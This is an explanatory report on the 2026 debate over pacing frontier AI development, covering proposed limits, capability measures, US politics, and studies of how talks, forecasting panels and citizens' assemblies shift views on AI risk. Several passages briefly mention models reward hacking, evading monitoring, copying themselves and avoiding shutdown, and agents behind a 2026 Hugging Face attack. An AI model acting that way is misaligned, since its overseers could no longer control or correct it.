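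On 30 November, Amodei followed his September call for a slower pace with principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main proposals. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it if the testers found it unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

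Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days and immediately uses it to develop the next. A 90-day waiting period would lengthen the cycle to 270 days, so the company would produce four generations in three years instead of six. The effect would be smaller if the company could do other useful work on the next model during the wait.

Amodei rejected a full pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not, but he did not say what evidence would persuade it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice can make the risks very small. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. He and Senator Bernie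 Sanders define superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. To enforce a ban based on that definition, someone would have to decide how to measure cognitive performance.

### How to measure a limit

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. To pass the first limit, they would mainly have to show that they could monitor their models.

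Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the main measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

loss = −(average of ln *p*)

perplexity = e^loss

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gave the right word a 1-in-4 chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a 1-in-2 chance would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain value. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results even though they would help its competitors.

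Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed OpenAI's openness but pointed out that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from a version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses:

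| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects companies to find ways around the limit. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores by unintended means. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research.

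The figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, though OpenAI had not proposed that. A member of METR's staff thought using perplexity would at least be better than limiting computing power, because companies keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. Kaplan's own figures support that view, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

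Pachocki and Kaplan work for rival companies, but they argued from published numbers, so the complaint that people argue about personalities instead of reasons doesn't apply to this part of the debate.

### The response in Washington

President Trump's first response was mainly about motives. WLRN reports that on 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' December report *AI leaders beg*.

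The two criticisms are hard to combine, because a rule can't both bankrupt the leading companies and protect their profits. Sacks could answer that Trump was discussing stricter rules than Amodei's. Some proposed rules would treat small developers differently from large ones. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would base its audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources.

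Trump later softened his tone. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. "Guardrails" could mean a law that lets officials stop a dangerous project or a promise that nobody enforces, so his acceptance of them means little until he backs a particular rule. Six AI and chip companies had signed a voluntary, non-binding commitment at the White House on 29 September.

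Congress could act without the president's support only by overriding his veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Wiblin thinks some narrower measures might win that much support, such as protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents to Congress.

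### What the dispute over pacing leaves out

People in the pacing dispute have argued most about who decides. Amodei would give the government power to block a model, Casar would have Congress forbid superintelligence outright, and Trump opposes binding rules. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but proposed no procedure for doing so. Countries without a leading AI company have hardly figured in these proposals, though a catastrophe would affect them too.

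They have also made some progress on evidence. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about measurements that others can check, and OpenAI has named monitoring as a condition for going further. But few of the people involved have offered evidence that would change someone's mind about the danger, which is different from a threshold for slowing down.

The debate offers little beyond personal estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. After Amodei's September essay, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked him for his p(doom), according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. To compare proposals, a lawmaker also needs an estimate of how much a 90-day wait or a ban would reduce that chance.

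The proposals mainly address the risk that self-improving AI escapes human control. Limits on dangerous models could also reduce misuse, but they would do much less about gradual erosion, which can happen with models that pass every safety test. Pacing might even concentrate power if only a few companies had government approval to build the strongest systems, although Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed.

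Who would bear the harm has received less attention. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* observes that shareholders can lose only what they invested, while everyone else would suffer from a catastrophe that no company could pay for. It argues that insurance and compensation work for a chemical plant explosion but not for existential harm, so governments must act beforehand. Amodei's November principles did not address jobs, although Anthropic had proposed help for workers in June.

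Nobody has given a full account of the costs of a waiting period. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and described the competitive cost as real, but gave no figure. Some of the costs can be estimated. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel. The part it can't cancel comes to roughly $41 billion a year, or $10 billion for every 90 days. A waiting period would waste only some of that, because the computers could go on serving customers. The harm to patients who get a new medicine 90 days later is harder to estimate, and so is the value of 90 more days to find a dangerous fault.

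## Ways of holding the debate and what they achieved

Since 2023, campaigners, universities, companies and forecasters have tried other ways of discussing AI risk and measured some of the results. A talk or a briefing can change the opinions of people new to the subject, making them more or less worried depending on what they hear. Experts who argued for eight weeks barely changed their estimates, though they learned where they disagreed. Citizens' assemblies have produced detailed proposals, but there is little sign that governments or companies acted on them.

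### Testing messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they put the messages to 1,063 Americans from online survey panels.

Each person answered 15 questions. A question displayed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important. A simple way to score a message is:

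score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked one as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times, it would score 0.2.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk had the lowest average. Existential risk was last or second to last in most age and political groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average a good deal. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the average for mental health, which was about zero without it.

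The scores are relative, so a message about extinction could move many people and still come last. They also measure what people found compelling, not what people did. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. This is a problem for a campaign built on jobs, the winning theme.

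Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for extinction to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The quick political response to Jacob Coxon's thread also counts against the idea that extinction can't move the public, though the Hugging Face attack had by then made the danger less abstract.

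The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign on AI or advise on its governance, and for the agency Blue State. They take existential risk seriously themselves. They hope that public anger over jobs and chatbots will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They admit that a campaign built on this anger could stall at a shallow measure, such as an age limit on chatbots.

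A message that mobilises people may also mislead them. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that a vivid story makes a harm seem more common than it is, and they recommend stories of real harms "regardless of how common they may be". A parent who hears about one tragedy involving a chatbot may greatly overestimate the danger to their own child. Campaigners could test each message by asking readers to estimate how common the harm is, and reject messages that make their estimates less accurate.

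### A book talk and a staged debate

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who had collected counterarguments from colleagues, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

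In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared anonymous surveys from before and after the event. Listeners estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not change range. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

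| Knew about the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that a model trained on human writing might understand human values better. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which could easily be chance. A simple explanation for the smaller changes among knowledgeable people is that they had heard most of the arguments before.

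People also became more confident, especially those who had known little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that listeners were updating their beliefs and not just becoming confused. However, a persuasive talk that was wrong would also raise confidence. The survey didn't ask people to explain the argument or the best reply to it, so it can't show whether they understood the subject better.

The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Half the audience did not complete both surveys, and some who did may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A useful follow-up would have a sceptic give a talk in the same format to a similar audience. If estimates fell by as much as they rose at Harvard, listeners were probably responding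 to whichever case they had just heard.

Reading seems to have less effect on specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles or excerpts about AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

A staged debate at least gives both sides equal prominence. On 22 June 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained support won. At the start, 67% backed the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* gives a three-point swing against it, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the audience still backed the motion.

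The scoring favours the side that starts with less support, because it has more people to win over. If each team had persuaded 10% of the audience members who disagreed with it, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, a net loss of 3.4. The actual swing was about what two equally persuasive teams would produce.

A notice from Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but this is the net swing, and many more people may have switched in opposite directions. The vote also doesn't show why people switched, so someone won over by a good joke counts the same as someone won over by a good argument. Steven Pinker gave a similar reason for refusing to debate Scott Alexander on stage.

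### Eight weeks of argument between experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, tried a slower format, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

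This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these median forecasts:

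| Forecast | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

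The two groups' estimates of the risk by 2100 hardly converged. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but only partly because of the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics reasoned from the world's usually slow pace of change and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans,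 a more intelligent species, arrived.

The project also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and has found a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal the present estimate:

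0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average were lower, the person would already expect to become less worried and should lower the estimate now. Good evidence can therefore change someone's mind a lot, but nobody can know the direction beforehand.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics, who were more impressed by demonstrations than by theory, would worry more if the answer was yes, and the other side would worry less if it was no. But the participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

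The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least partly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, although OpenAI could still switch its agents off. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would show whether they meant what they said in 2023.

The remaining gap may matter less for policy than it appears to. Several sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. A television debate between a "doomer" and a sceptic would probably never reach this agreement.

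### Forecasting panels since then

The institute's later work uses larger groups. In a panel that began in 2025, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every month or so. The institute can see whether their views converge as AI develops, though participants don't have to persuade one another.

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on how important AI will be. Participants rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. This narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to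 7.25. Agriculture is at level 9 even though it never threatened to end human life, so people can agree on AI's level and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) deals with danger directly. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI remains an assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert's answers were:

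| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Separating slow from rapid progress shows how much of a disagreement is about speed. Suppose two people accept every number in the table and treat these two cases as the only possibilities. If one thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress and the other a 90% chance, their overall estimates for 2100 will be 2.8% and 9.2%. They disagree only about speed, though they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, so an interviewer should ask them how fast they expect progress to be.

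The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Panel members most often expected a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure. They disagreed over whether disasters like these would lead governments to act before something much worse happened.

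Forecasting records don't yet show which side to trust about 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject specialists in an earlier tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Experts can also rank dangers without forecasting extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for likelihood and severity. They placed dangerous AI capabilities among the likely sources of the five most severe harms over the next five years. Such a ranking gives officials a list to work from, but it depends on the experts' judgement.

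### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen at random to resemble the population, who study an issue and make recommendations. A deliberative poll also starts with a random sample, but its main result is a measure of how the participants' opinions change. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organisers poll the participants, give them balanced briefings, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, then poll them again. On complicated policy questions, this can bring political opponents closer together.

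In November 2025 EPFL, a Swiss federal university, and the University of Geneva held an assembly. The government's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and a weighted draw selected 40 participants with a mix of ages, education levels and political views. They heard from experts and two members of parliament, picked five issues and voted on 20 proposals.

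EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the share of the 734 survey respondents who were very or extremely concerned about each problem:

| Problem | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% |
| Loss of privacy | 65% |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
| Lost jobs | 59% |
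| Biased decisions | 50% |

Loss of control was in the middle of the list, slightly above jobs. The 40 participants asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of their 20 proposals dealt specifically with a system that escapes control. They also wanted a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, labels for work made by people, and a task force against cybercrime.

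They also wanted lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. EPFL had organised the assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction, which covered Swiss AI projects. The participants rated the organisers as very neutral, which is reassuring about how the sessions felt, but people can't easily notice what a briefing has left out. The funding proposal would be more convincing if the organiser had less to gain from it.

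The same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefings for balance. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. The poll was about how companies should deploy agents, so it can't show how participants would have ranked the risk of extinction.

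A month earlier, Stanford had also held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about things such as jobs and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 254 people deliberated and 340 others were in control groups. The control groups help separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news.

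Deliberation doesn't necessarily make people more afraid of AI. The Swiss participants reported a more favourable view of it by the end. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page of research summaries, describes an earlier experiment with a control group, in which people who learned about concrete uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them. At Harvard, where the subject was extinction, listeners became more worried. The organisers' choice of subject probably had a large influence on whether people became more supportive or more worried.

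### Whether anyone acted on the results

The Swiss report offers its proposals as a basis for future political work but does not say that any official has adopted one. Meta's summary, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, last updated in March 2026, lists what the company learned from the Stanford poll but also names no product that it changed as a result. Stanford says more companies will join the next forum, which shows interest in the exercise but not yet any effect on AI agents.

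Similarly, in Ireland, a jury of 24 citizens met from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare and made 25 recommendations, including strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reported that a parliamentary committee then recommended a citizens' assembly on AI as a whole. The committee repeated the recommendation in a second report in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties.

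Ordinary consultations, in which governments invite written comments, may do no better. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concludes that policymakers are not really listening.

Some people want to give citizens a more permanent role. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a standing assembly in Britain, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants international talks on AI to include citizens' deliberation. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, goes further and proposes a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development.

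Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, so hunters leave only when they stop trusting the others. Likewise, companies and countries might all prefer a safe pace but race because they expect their rivals to. To keep to a safe pace, they need inspections and a witness whom all sides believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that inspectors engaged by the companies could reassure a rival government.

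The comparison assumes that everyone prefers a shared slowdown to winning, which may be wrong for a government that sees AI as a route to military dominance. An assembly would also depend on inspectors to detect secret training. But it could determine how much risk people are willing to accept, which inspectors can't. The Swiss and Irish examples suggest that, before an assembly meets, governments should promise to respond by a deadline and give reasons for every proposal they reject.

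### Changing how journalists report

Better reporting would reach far more people than any assembly. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reviews research on what needs to change. He finds that reporters tend to follow the industry's lead and take its claims at face value. He considers this a broader problem than the obsession with killer robots that many technologists complain about, though he accepts that some coverage fits their description. In his institute's 2018 study of British news, 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

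This suggests that reporters should state a source's interests, and do so for optimists as well as pessimists. They should also separate what a source has seen from what the source predicts. A headline such as "AI could kill us all by 2030, says insider" does neither. A report on Coxon's resignation could instead have begun like this:

Jacob Coxon, who has left Anthropic and still owns shares in OpenAI, says many of his former colleagues privately fear that AI could kill everyone. Three Anthropic researchers have backed his account. He has not explained how AI would do this.

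This version is longer, but readers can see which part has support and which part is missing. It also includes a financial interest most readers would not have known about. A reporter quoting Jensen Huang's reassurances would likewise mention that his company sells AI chips.

Pictures need the same care. An article about hiring software could use a photograph of a job applicant to show who is affected, or a screenshot of the software to show what it does. For an article about agents that break into computers, a simple diagram of the route they took would be more informative than a picture of a robot at a keyboard.

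The case for these changes rests mostly on common sense, because the research Nielsen reviews describes coverage and doesn't test remedies. There is some evidence that presentation matters, since Petersen and Almor found that wording that makes AI sound like an agent affects whom readers hold responsible. An editor could test the rest cheaply by showing readers the same article with different openings and pictures, then asking them what the source knows firsthand, what is only a prediction, and what kind of system the article is about.
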